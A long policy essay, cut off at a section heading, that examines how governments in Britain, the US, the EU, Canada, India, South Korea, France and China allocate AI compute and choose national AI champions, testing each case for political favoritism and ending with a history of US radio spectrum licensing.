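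Other applicants then score the proposal. Each of them reviews up to five proposals and gives one to five stars, based on four criteria:

- fit with the priority fields, and credible research results;
- ambition, or an opportunity that would not exist without the AIRR;
- past use of GPUs, and evidence that the work now needs more of them;
- how the applicant will handle ethical questions.

The third criterion covers much of what a technical check would. On an earlier AIRR route, UKRI went further and expected applicants to have tested their software on a small award. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and withheld the remaining hours until the project proved feasible.

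Applicants who review each other have a reason to mark rivals down. Under UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), reviewers therefore belong to different pools from the applicants they review, so a harsh score can't improve a reviewer's own ranking. Under UKRI's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, reviewers who give consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores also lose their own applications. UKRI tries to avoid obvious conflicts of interest when it assigns reviews, but it relies on reviewers to declare the rest. A reviewer can still raise the score of a former colleague they like, though that would be personal rather than political favoritism and would affect only one of several scores.

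UKRI next sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first, and the middle tier competes for what is left, partly by lottery. Suppose the company's pool has 2 million hours, the top tier takes 1.5 million, and four middle-tier proposals each want 500,000. Each would have a one-in-four chance. Over a six-month project, the winner could run about 114 chips around the clock.

A team from UKRI and the ministry makes the final decision, and political favoritism could enter most directly at this stage. UKRI does not explain when the team may depart from the tiers, and it reserves the right to change the assessment process. An official who helped a weak applicant would have to pass over a stronger one, which should leave a trace in UKRI's files. Outsiders are unlikely to see it, because UKRI does not appear to publish the winners or success rates for its AIRR routes. Publishing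 them would give researchers many cases to study. Junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that more than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI in January.

### A separate route for startups

Some British startups can avoid peer review by other applicants. DSIT gave two government bodies their own share of the AIRR and let them decide who uses it. These are the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies.

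In April 2026 the unit chose its first six startups and made up to 1 million GPU hours available to each, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The combined maximum of 6 million hours is three-quarters of what UKRI later offered in its whole open call. The unit also got the right to invest first in several of the six, so the state has a financial interest in picking companies that will grow.

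By June the unit had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 17 months of Isambard-AI's entire output. The unit had backed 11 startups, five of them with equity, when it invested in the chip designer Olix, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Even if all 11 got compute, that would be only about one startup for every 18 applications.

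The unit judges applicants on strategic relevance, technical quality, growth prospects and need for compute. These criteria are reasonable, but "strategic relevance" can be interpreted broadly, and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* reserves the compute time for "a small number" of companies. Its staff therefore have more discretion than UKRI's reviewers.

Members of Parliament have asked about the unit's leadership. Its managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, is a former venture investor and the daughter-in-law of Tony Blair, a former prime minister from the Labour Party, which now governs (EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*). Narayan replied that over 60 candidates had competed for the job and that ministers had no say in the choice (*Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). He said she stays out of decisions that touch her personal or financial interests. The first six awards came before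 her appointment, and there is no known allegation that her family ties affected a later one.

The chair's business ties may matter more in practice. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding* reported that James Wise remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. Balderton invests in the kind of company that applies to the unit. A public list of who recused themselves from which decisions would answer most of the questions about both of them.

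### Who judges elsewhere

| Route | Who may apply | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| UK open call | UK researchers and companies | Other applicants, then officials |
| UK Sovereign AI | UK startups | The unit itself |
| US NAIRR | US researchers; small firms with federal grants | Volunteer reviewers |
| EuroHPC Playground | Small firms, startups and new users | Nobody scores; staff check eligibility and technical fit |
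| EuroHPC Large Scale | Firms that need over 50,000 GPU hours | An industrial selection group |
| Canada, academic | University faculty | Technical and scientific reviewers |
| Canada, companies | Firms with under 500 staff | Officials, then the minister |
| India, foundation models | Companies and research groups | The IT ministry |

EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership with its member states and some neighbors, gives companies computing time through centers called AI Factories. EuroHPC's *Playground Access AI Factories* promises an answer within two working days and grants time in the order people apply. This leaves almost no room for political favoritism, although it gives an advantage to people who hear about the program early.

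Larger requests depend more on evaluators' judgment. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*, companies that want more than 50,000 GPU hours apply through the Large Scale route, where a group of evaluators selects the projects. Companies can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of its machines. Winners of certain EU startup awards skip further evaluation and get priority, so the officials who give those awards in effect also allocate the compute.

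In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) combines time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits from technology companies. It is open to researchers and educators at US institutions, but startups and small businesses need a federal grant to qualify, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If political favoritism affected those grants, it would also affect which of these companies could apply for compute, even if the volunteers who review NAIRR proposals were fair.

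The NAIRR also shows how an administration can steer compute openly. In 2024, NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* gave first preference to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. Researchers working on other subjects came second. This is a policy preference, not favoritism, but it means that a new government can redirect the program without intervening in individual applications.

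Political favoritism may affect more publicly funded compute in future. On September 1, 2026, the National Science Foundation replaced the NAIRR's temporary pilot with a five-year, $35 million agreement for a permanent operations center, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). The program publishes its allocations, so a researcher could work out which universities get the most. Calculating success rates would also require data on rejected proposals.

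### Canada's ministerial decision

Canada runs separate programs for academics and companies. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) gives academic applications a technical review and a scientific review, scales the requested amounts of GPU time, and publishes a list of the winning projects. The committee in charge includes representatives of every regional partner and every site that hosts a national machine, according to the Alliance's *RAC application guide*. These representatives know the machines well, but they also work for institutions whose researchers apply.

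The program for companies is more political. The federal innovation department (ISED) offers up to C$300 million through its *AI Compute Access Fund* to help smaller companies rent compute. BetaKit's *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment* reported that each winner receives between C$100,000 and C$5 million, which covers two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services or half the cost of foreign ones. The larger subsidy for Canadian services is industrial policy, and the government announced it in advance.

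The department assessed applications for technical feasibility, commercial potential, risk and expected benefits, according to the Government of Canada (2026). But officials did not make the final decision. ISED's *Update on AI Compute Access Fund Project Selection* (2026), a briefing note marked "For Decision", went to the minister's office on April 23, 2026. On May 12 the minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$66 million for 44 companies.

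Ministers often approve this kind of spending, which gives them a chance to add or remove recipients, but their approval alone isn't evidence of interference. Solomon called the fund "oversubscribed", according to RefDesk's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies*, so presumably some rejected applicants could have been funded in place of any company he might have favored.

The money was spread fairly widely. ProposalForge's *AI Compute Access Fund* lists recipients in nine of the ten provinces, and the largest award was C$3.4 million, or 5% of the total. The ten largest awards made up just under half of the total.

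British Columbia received 25% of the money, spread over 8 of the 44 projects, though only about 14% of Canadians live there. Because the province has a large technology industry, its number of applications would be a better basis for comparison than its population, which is a poor one. Solomon is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, so the success rate of applicants from that region would be at least as informative.

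### One company's share in India

India's program, the IndiaAI Mission, has much more concentrated results. It offers subsidized chips to startups, academics and public bodies. The Lokmat Times (2026) reported that by March 2026 the program had 38,231 chips, which users could rent for about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, and had approved 190 projects. Of these, 78 were with government entities.

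In 2025 the startup Sarvam AI was due to receive ₹987 million in chip subsidies, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. That was roughly 88% of the total the scheme had given out by then, about ₹1.12 billion. The government had picked Sarvam to build a large Indian AI model. How other applicants fared matters more to the fairness of the compute program than officials' reasons for backing a national champion.

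Sarvam's large share has a partly innocent explanation. Training a large model takes far more chips than most research, and Sarvam was the first company selected. Its share has probably fallen as others were added. By February 2026 the mission had chosen 12 teams from more than 500 proposals, or about 2%, according to PIB, the government's press office. PIB describes all 12 as startups, though one is the research lab of Tech Mahindra, a very large IT company.

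How officials classify a company's model can more than double its subsidy. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the government would pay the full compute bill for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, but only 40% for other work. For Sarvam's bill of about ₹2.47 billion, a 40% subsidy would be ₹987 million, and full payment would add another ₹1.48 billion. A company with a borderline case therefore has a strong reason to persuade officials that its model counts as a foundation model.

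Chips may be less scarce in India than the competition for these places suggests. The website veda.ng counted 305 users, some possibly listed twice, in figures the government gave to Parliament, against tens of thousands of chips. It also cited a 2025 warning from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research center, that difficult eligibility rules would leave chips underused. Access is worth little as a political favor when chips are idle, but rules that shut out small applicants while chips go unused would still be unfair, whether or not anyone intended it.

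### Where the machines go

Politicians usually care where a supercomputer is built because it brings jobs, investment and prestige. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 AI Factories, including sites in Barcelona, Sofia, Athens and Kajaani, Finland, according to interface's *AI Factories*. EuroHPC's governing board, on which the participating countries sit, then approved 13 smaller sites called antennas (DevelopmentAid, 2025). Each bidder for an antenna had to come from a single country and represent that country's commitment.

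There are so many sites that few governments got nothing. This looks more like a bargain between countries than favoritism toward a party's allies. It also spreads expertise to places that had little, though it may mean smaller machines. A machine's location affects who can use it, because EuroHPC allocates only its own share of the computing time and the host country controls the rest.

The EU is using a more competitive process for its planned gigafactories, which would each have more than 100,000 advanced chips. Under the *AIGF Tender Specifications* (2026), bids receive separate scores for technical quality, potential impact and financial feasibility. Publishing these scores would make it easier to notice if a weak bid won. Evaluators still have some discretion in judging "potential impact", and gigafactories are valuable enough to give governments a strong reason to lobby the evaluators.

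Canada has tried both a closed and an open approach. In 2025 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the academic competition, invited seven institutions, all existing compute providers, to bid for up to C$40 million of new AI hardware (*The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources*). That was probably the fastest way to install chips, but a university without a machine could not use the program to get its first one. The innovation department, ISED, took applications for a much larger public supercomputer until June 1, 2026 (*Program guide*). The Logic reported that Simon Fraser University and Queen's University had announced a joint plan. Simon Fraser already hosts a national system, so experience may count for a lot here too.

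### The advantage of good staff

Large, experienced institutions tend to do well in these competitions for reasons unrelated to politics. UKRI sets no limit on the number of applications from one organization. If each proposal has an independent 20% chance, a university that submits ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of winning at least one award, compared with 20% for a small college that submits one. UKRI also gives credit for past GPU use, which helps applicants who already had access.

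Many applicants also fail because they can't explain how many chip-hours they need. A university with research-computing staff can run a small test and scale up the result, while a first-time applicant may have to guess. Training can narrow this gap. *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), for example, gives applicants sample estimates and lists common reasons for rejection. Small trial awards also help, because they let newcomers build the track record that reviewers want. The NAIRR reviews requests for these awards in about two weeks, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026).

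Some rules disadvantage larger companies. Canada's fund excludes firms with 500 or more employees, and Britain requires medium-sized companies to pay a larger share of their project costs than small ones. The special routes for startups instead speed up access for the companies officials consider most promising, and a startup with experienced investors will usually know how to present itself as one of them.

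Political favoritism is easier to separate from these advantages in compute allocation than in chip licensing, because peer-review scores give an independent measure of merit. If officials repeatedly choose proposals from government strongholds over others with the same score, grant-writing skill can't explain the pattern.

### How closely has anyone looked?

There is no clear evidence that political ties decided who got computing time in any of the five programs. But outsiders can mostly see only the winners, which limits how reassuring this is. British ministers have answered written questions about the Sovereign AI Unit in a few paragraphs each. Their account of how Ashman was hired is detailed enough to check, but it doesn't show how the unit ranked the companies that applied. India's government has given Parliament counts of users by category, and journalists used published subsidy figures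 to find that Sarvam had received a large share. Those figures don't explain why its share was so large.

Canada may be the easiest place to get better evidence of whether politicians interfered. If the briefing note of April 23 contained a ranked list, anyone could compare it with the 44 companies that Solomon announced 19 days later. Identical lists would largely rule out interference at that stage, and any differences would show which companies to ask him about.

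## How do governments choose national AI champions?

Sarvam received most of India's early chip subsidies because the government had already picked it to build a large Indian model. Naming a champion means deliberately treating one firm better than its rivals, so unequal treatment is weak evidence of political favoritism here, though it would be a warning sign in export licensing. Judging favoritism depends instead on how the government chose the firm and whether others had a real chance.

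### The case for champions and the case against

The main economic argument for choosing a national champion is scale. A large model has a high fixed cost, and ten teams with 1,000 chips each can't train the models that one team with 10,000 can.

Governments also worry about losing access to foreign models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reported that Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean AI official, cited the June 2026 US order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a reason for Korea to keep its own capability. A champion may also produce spillovers, benefits it can't charge for, such as trained engineers who move to other firms. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) found that the industries South Korea promoted in the 1970s grew faster than others and stayed ahead after the support ended.

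The first argument against choosing a champion is that officials usually know less than investors about which firm will succeed, and AI can change completely during one subsidy program. State support can also make the choice look right afterwards, because a firm with free chips attracts engineers and customers that its rivals then lack. And the larger the support on offer, the more a firm will spend on lobbying for it. Philippe Aghion, Jing Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, found that Chinese subsidies raised productivity more when officials spread them across the firms in an industry. The scale argument recommends concentrating support instead, and South Korea has now tried both approaches.

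### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest to build a domestic model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Fifteen consortia applied. In August the government selected five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left.

The state supplies data and chips. An official told Ahn Se-jun (2026) of the news site iNews24 that each team still competing in late 2026 gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200s, which would cost around 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months.

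Several of the people in charge of Korea's AI policy came from the competing companies. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, whose ministry runs the contest, had led LG AI Research. Ha, the president's first AI secretary, had led an AI center at Naver Cloud, and Han Seong-sook, the minister for small businesses, had been Naver's chief executive. The government has few other places in the country to find officials who understand large models, but these appointments made suspicion of favoritism almost certain whichever company won.

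The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of a model), 35 for expert review and 25 for user experience. LG came first in all three and scored 90.2, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The five teams averaged 79.7, so the other four averaged about 77.

### What Naver's elimination shows

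Naver scored well enough to advance, but the ministry disqualified it because the contest required teams to train their own weights, the settings a model learns in training. Naver's model used video and audio encoders, which turn pictures and sound into numbers the model can process. Naver had taken the encoders' weights from another developer's open model and left them unchanged.

The result is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that former Naver employees in government would protect the company. Naver's use of borrowed weights was also hard to dispute, because the company had described them in its own technical report. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry had checked the other teams' reports and found that they met the requirement, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*.

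But the rule was less clear than the disqualification suggests. Ryu said using outside encoders was common and the problem was leaving their weights frozen. He promised more specific standards for the next round, including scores that depend on how much training a team did itself. Under such a scale, Naver might have lost points instead of being disqualified. Naver also argued that it had its own encoders, but the ministry did not consider this because the evaluation had already finished.

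The ministry had planned to eliminate one team, The Asia Business Daily reported, but it dropped both Naver and NC AI and opened a new competition for the empty place. Asked whether this was favoritism, Ryu said the aim was to let as many companies as possible use scarce chips. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all declined to apply (The Financial News, *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round*, 2026), though they were the obvious candidates if the extra place was meant to favor a large company. A startup, Motif Technologies, won it.

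Naver's loss is weak evidence of whether officials favored anyone else. Former colleagues of Bae and Ha were competing against each other, so at least one official's old employer could lose even in a biased contest. Naver was also still able to win other government work. In September a Naver consortium beat one led by SK Telecom for a state project to build a cybersecurity model, The Korea Times reported.

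### The AI secretary's Upstage shares

The most serious conflict of interest involved Upstage. Ha had advised the startup on AI education since 2021, with Naver's permission, and received 10,000 shares that would become fully his over six years. He was still the president's AI secretary when the government selected Upstage in August 2025.

Upstage says Ha followed standard procedures. Jun (2026), in *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory*, reports that after Ha took office, 4,444 shares he had not yet earned went back to the company's chief executive at 100 won each, and the other 5,556 went into a blind trust. A lawyer close to Han Dong-hoon, who beat Ha in a parliamentary election in June 2026, suggested that the chief executive might be holding the returned shares for Ha until he left office. Startups often take back unearned shares at a nominal price, so the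 low price alone doesn't support that theory, though a side agreement to return the shares to Ha would.

The shares in the trust are a clearer problem, because Ha knew what he had put in. At an assumed price of 30,000 won each (reports put it in the tens of thousands), they would have been worth about 167 million won, or $120,000, and their value depended partly on the government's decisions. That is enough to justify keeping him out of any decision about Upstage.

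In November opposition lawmaker Cho Bae-sook revived the accusation in parliament, pointing out that Upstage had advanced while Naver had not. According to Lee Hyun-ji (2026) of the news site Pressian, Ryu replied that experts had chosen the teams fairly and that Ha had not influenced the result. Cho also cited Upstage's 560 billion won of new investment. Jun attributed all of it to a government-backed fund, but Lee Hyun-ji reported that the fund provided 130 billion won and private investors 430 billion. If those figures are right, private investors risked over three times as much money as the state put in, which makes it harder to attribute Upstage's success to Ha's position. But those investors may have expected the government to keep supporting the company.

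### Why did the top benchmark score lose?

Motif's elimination in August 2026 raised harder questions about the scoring than Naver's had. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model did best by a wide margin on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The ministry gave this widely used benchmark 25 of the 100 points in its evaluation. The third column below divides each team's index score by four, which reproduces the gap of about four points that Motif complained of.

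| Team | Index score | Approximate points out of 25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 11.8 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.3 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.8 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.8 | Advanced |

The ministry said Motif had lost on usability and practical application, which is possible given the scores. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert review and 5 points apart in the user evaluation, so a team could lose up to 7.4 points across the two, more than Motif had gained on the index. Ryu told Ahn that scores from 185 members of the public, worth 10 points, had not changed the outcome, so Motif probably lost its place because of the experts' and specialist users' judgments.

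LG's team, which the minister used to lead, had the lowest index score and advanced, while a small startup with the highest score did not. Favoritism toward LG could explain that result, but so could a sincere preference for models that businesses can use. The ministry had published the weights and, by its account, agreed on them with the companies. But it had also chosen to raise the weight of usability in the expert review from 10 points to 15 after the first round.

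Motif asked for detailed scores and asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing. If they had, a well-known brand could have helped LG and SK Telecom without anyone in government intervening. The ministry has published averages and gaps but not each team's scores, saying that publishing those could harm the companies. Releasing the reviewers' individual scores anonymously would show whether a few reviewers had been unusually generous to LG. Bae himself said in August that the evaluation system might be out of date.

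### Ten times the chips

In October the government announced a second, much larger program, a frontier AI project. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion won to provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, according to Nam, in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Companies must match the money. Ryu said the contestants had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources, and he admitted that the contest had stigmatized the teams it eliminated.

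Bae told parliament that the ministry had first considered giving the project to the contest's two eventual winners. It decided on a separate open competition because giving them ten times as many chips would have brought accusations of concentrating support on particular firms. It also switched from grants to equity so that the public would share in any profit. Ryu told Ahn in a later interview that the winners may still get some priority, but that other companies, including startups, should have a fair chance.

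Opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha worried that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could become a privilege for a few, and he asked for records of how the government had decided on it. According to Seo Hyo-bin (2026) of iNews24, Bae said that he had proposed the project himself, that the president had not ordered it, and that officials had kept minutes of only some meetings. Missing minutes are common when officials are still developing an idea, but they would make a later accusation of favoritism much harder to test.

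The South Korean ministry planned to invite applications after parliament passed the 2027 budget and choose the recipients around February, when it also expected to name the contest's two winners. Kim Dong-won (2026) of ZDNet Korea reported the day after parliament's December 2 session that the 2027 AI budget was 9.4 trillion won. Industry representatives and academics were already asking the government to buy Korean AI as well as fund it. If the government owns part of the champion, it will have a financial reason to prefer that company's products.

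### France: Mistral and a former minister

France backed Mistral AI without holding a contest like Korea's. Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, became the leading European model developer largely with private money. The public investment bank Bpifrance bought shares in the company, President Emmanuel Macron urged people on television to download its chatbot, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use its models.

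Cédric O, France's digital minister from 2019 to 2022, was a founding adviser to Mistral. Few founding advisers know the government as well as he does. He paid about €176 for shares that the magazine Capital valued at around €23 million by the end of 2023. The low purchase price was not unusual, since founders' shares are usually cheap.

France requires its ethics authority, the HATVP, to review former ministers' new jobs. In 2022 it let O set up as a consultant on condition that he not lobby his former government colleagues for three years. Later that year it blocked him from joining the board of the technology company Atos, which had dealings with the state while he was in office. Its decisions distinguished a board seat that could look like a reward for past favors from consulting work, where the main risk was future lobbying.

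O could not have favored Mistral as minister, because it was founded almost a year after he left office. Critics focused on what he did afterward. In September 2023 he and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined a government advisory committee on generative AI. That November, France opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, which suited Mistral. O said he had respected the authority's conditions. Germany and Italy took the same position as France, and Germany also had a model developer to protect, so the French government had reasons to take this position without his influence. But a ban on lobbying does less to limit a former minister's influence if he can still advise the government through an official committee.

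Private investment is some independent evidence that Mistral was a reasonable choice. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the company, valuing it at €11.7 billion. The defense agreement is easier to question, because investors' interest in Mistral doesn't show that the ministry compared it with other suppliers.

### Cohere and Sarvam

Canada gave its largest early award without a competition. On December 5, 2024, Justin Trudeau's Liberal government launched a C$2 billion strategy for AI compute. The next day, before any rival could have prepared an application, it announced up to C$240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. The award was more than three times what 44 smaller companies later shared in the first round of Canada's compute fund.

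A plausible reason for skipping the competition is that Cohere was the only Canadian company developing large general-purpose language models at that scale. But a government can test whether only one firm qualifies by publishing its requirements and waiting a month for responses. The choice also only partly served Canada's stated aim, because Cohere planned to use the money in a data center run by CoreWeave, an American company. In August 2025, under a new prime minister from the same party, the government signed an agreement with Cohere to explore using its products in the public service. Each deal makes the next one easier to justify, though Cohere's technology may well merit this agreement.

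India invited proposals and announced in April 2025 that it had chosen Sarvam from 67 applicants to build the country's first state-backed foundation model, with 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan had spent years working on Aadhaar, the national identity system, and the agency that runs it had signed an agreement with Sarvam a month earlier. Raghavan's work on Aadhaar is both a government connection and a qualification, since few Indian engineers have built anything used by over a billion people. The announcement gave no scores for the other 66 applicants, so outsiders could not tell whether the connection or the qualification had influenced the choice.

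Unlike Korea, India committed the chips to Sarvam before seeing a model of the kind it wanted. Sarvam's first release after the award, in May 2025, was an adaptation of a Mistral model and drew considerable ridicule. In February 2026 it presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. These models make the choice of Sarvam look more reasonable, although another team with the same chips might have done as well.

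### From American grants to a stake in Intel

The United States has chosen chip manufacturers under two administrations in very different ways. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories in the country. The Biden administration published its criteria, examined each company's finances and paid out money as projects reached agreed milestones. By early 2024, makers of advanced chips had asked for more than $70 billion, against the $28 billion that Commerce planned to spend on them. The largest final awards went to four companies:

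- Intel, up to $7.9 billion;
- TSMC, $6.6 billion;
- Micron, $6.2 billion;
- Samsung, $4.7 billion.

President Biden announced Intel's preliminary award in March 2024 in Arizona, a closely contested state in that year's election. But Intel had chosen the site years before, and it also received money for Ohio, which Biden had little hope of winning. The choice of companies is hard to attribute to politics because almost no others could make advanced chips, but officials had more freedom to decide how much to give each one.

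In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the unpaid part of Intel's support into shares. On August 7 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. They met on August 11, and on August 22 the government agreed to take 9.9% of the company, paying $8.9 billion that it had already awarded but not yet handed over. It bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each when the market price was $24.80. The discount was worth

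433.3 million × ($24.80 − $20.47) ≈ $1.9 billion.

The government got its Intel shares at a good price for taxpayers, and supporters of the deal argue that the public should get something back when it gives a company money. Intel received its money sooner and escaped rules that could have forced it to repay earlier grants. But Tan, Intel's chief executive, negotiated while the president was calling for his dismissal, which was closer to coercion than favoritism. TSMC and Micron kept their grants, and an official told The Wall Street Journal that the government did not plan to seek shares in companies that were increasing their American investment. That is a policy reason, but no published rule said how much investment was enough.

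The US government's stake in Intel creates a continuing conflict of interest, because the government also sets tariffs on Intel's competitors, licenses their exports and buys chips for the military. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, but it can still use these other powers to help Intel. Other companies may help Intel too. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, while it needed export licenses from the Commerce Department. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no involvement, and Nvidia had commercial reasons for the deal, but it could also have invested to please the president without being asked.

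### Tariff exemptions and the AI Exports Program

The administration has also rewarded companies for promising to invest. On August 6, 2025, Trump announced a 100% tariff on imported chips that would not apply to companies building in the United States. With him was Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who had just pledged to invest another $100 billion in the country and gave him a plaque on a gold base. The administration published no formula for how large a pledge had to be to earn an exemption, or for what would happen to a company that broke its pledge.

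The January 2026 tariff was only 25% and covered a narrow range of chips. The White House said it might add a broader tariff later, with relief for companies that invested at home. An agreement with Taiwan that month showed how a rule could determine such relief. A Taiwanese company building an American factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of the chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. A company planning to make 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. Officials still have to check the plans, but a chief executive can't change the multiple with a gift or a speech.

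The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, leaves more to officials' judgment. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for foreign buyers. The commerce secretary, after consulting other departments, selects the priority packages, which get help from government lenders and diplomats. The order lists what a proposal must contain and requires compliance with export controls, but it sets no rule for ranking qualifying proposals. Because each package needs many suppliers, the program could also favor large companies that can assemble a group, or the partners they choose.

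### China: permission to buy, and corruption at the chip fund

China chooses national AI champions partly by deciding which companies may buy American chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to import more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200s in total, while other companies waited. The startup DeepSeek reportedly received conditional approval soon afterwards. The seller also needs a US license, so both governments must now separately approve the buyers. Few of the approved chips had reportedly arrived by August.

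The government's obvious policy aim is to give its best developers enough foreign chips to compete without destroying demand for Huawei's. The reported choices fit that aim, but they also fit a preference for politically connected companies, because China's largest technology companies have good political connections. Beijing has not published its criteria or a list of refused applicants, and companies it refuses have little reason to complain in public.

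The evidence of wrongdoing is much stronger for China's chip investments. The government set up a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and has raised three rounds of capital for it, the latest worth 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in 2024. In 2022 investigators detained or opened cases against several people who ran the fund or the firm managing its money, including the fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that was partly state-owned and had received support from the fund. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and for steering business to friends at Unigroup's expense.

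Zhao's crimes were mainly personal enrichment, not favoritism by the officials who chose Unigroup as a champion, but they show how state backing can put enormous sums within reach of one executive. The fund also supported companies that made real technical progress, such as the memory maker Yangtze Memory, so the corruption does not mean that its choices were all bad. Because the Communist Party controls both the fund's leadership and the investigators, the cases can't show how many others did the same and kept their political protection.

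## What happened when radio spectrum moved from hearings to lotteries to auctions?

For more than fifty years, US officials awarded radio and television licenses by comparing the applicants and picking the one they judged best, much as governments now choose AI champions. Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls and mobile data. Two stations on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so usually only one can use it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has used hearings, lotteries and auctions to choose between rival applicants, which makes it possible to see how favoritism changed with the method.

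### Hearings and the "public interest"

A 1927 law made the public interest the test for granting a radio license. When several applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC held a comparative hearing, which resembled a trial. Lawyers questioned witnesses, an examiner recommended a winner, and the commissioners voted. Critics call this method, known as comparative selection, a beauty contest. The winner paid nothing for a license that could be worth millions. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) cites an estimate that about 80% of the profits of stations on VHF, the main television band, were economic rent from the license.

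The best-known suspicion of favoritism concerns Lyndon Johnson's family. In 1943, when Johnson was a Texas congressman, his wife Lady Bird bought KTBC, a small radio station in Austin. Slate's *The Honest Graft of Lady Bird Johnson* (2007), which draws on Robert Caro's Johnson biography, says the previous owners had faced five years of delays and unfavorable rulings at the FCC. Under the Johnsons, the station soon got permission to broadcast around the clock on a better frequency, and in 1945 to increase its power fivefold. Johnson had helped save the FCC from abolition, and an FCC official remembered him phoning about the station and refusing to take no for an answer.

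This is better evidence than suspicious timing because the station was the same under both owners. But a new owner may also bring more money and better engineers, and Johnson always denied applying any pressure.

The family's later television license is harder to judge. The FCC assigned Austin only one commercial VHF channel, and nobody but the Johnsons applied for it. William Ray, a former FCC official, wrote that a rival application would have wasted money because of the Johnsons' political influence. Frank Stanton, a former president of CBS, rejected the accusation in an interview published by the Columbia University Oral History Research Office (2006). He said a committee of FCC staff had made the assignment for understandable reasons, and that few people wanted a television license then because the business was so expensive. Stanton knew the industry well, but CBS supplied the Johnsons'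 stations with programs. The FCC held no hearing because there was only one applicant, so there is no record of why others did not apply.

The scandal over Miami's Channel 10 left much clearer evidence. The examiner recommended a local radio station, WKAT, but in February 1957 the commissioners chose a subsidiary of National Airlines. They found it equal to two rivals on several criteria and preferred its plan to have the owners manage the station. A year later a House investigation revealed that Richard Mack, who had voted for the airline, had been taking loans from a friend, a lawyer who lobbied him for the airline. Mack resigned. The first trial ended in a mistrial because one juror refused to convict. The government then dropped the case against Mack because of his health, and the lawyer was acquitted at a second trial.

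Two of the losing applicants had also tried to sway commissioners in private. The FCC disqualified three of the four applicants for trying to win through "factors unrelated to the merits", according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *WKAT, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1961), and gave the license to the only one left, L. B. Wilson, Inc. The hearings had produced a full public record and an examiner's reasoned recommendation, but neither had prevented or exposed the lobbying.

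### Coase's case for selling licenses

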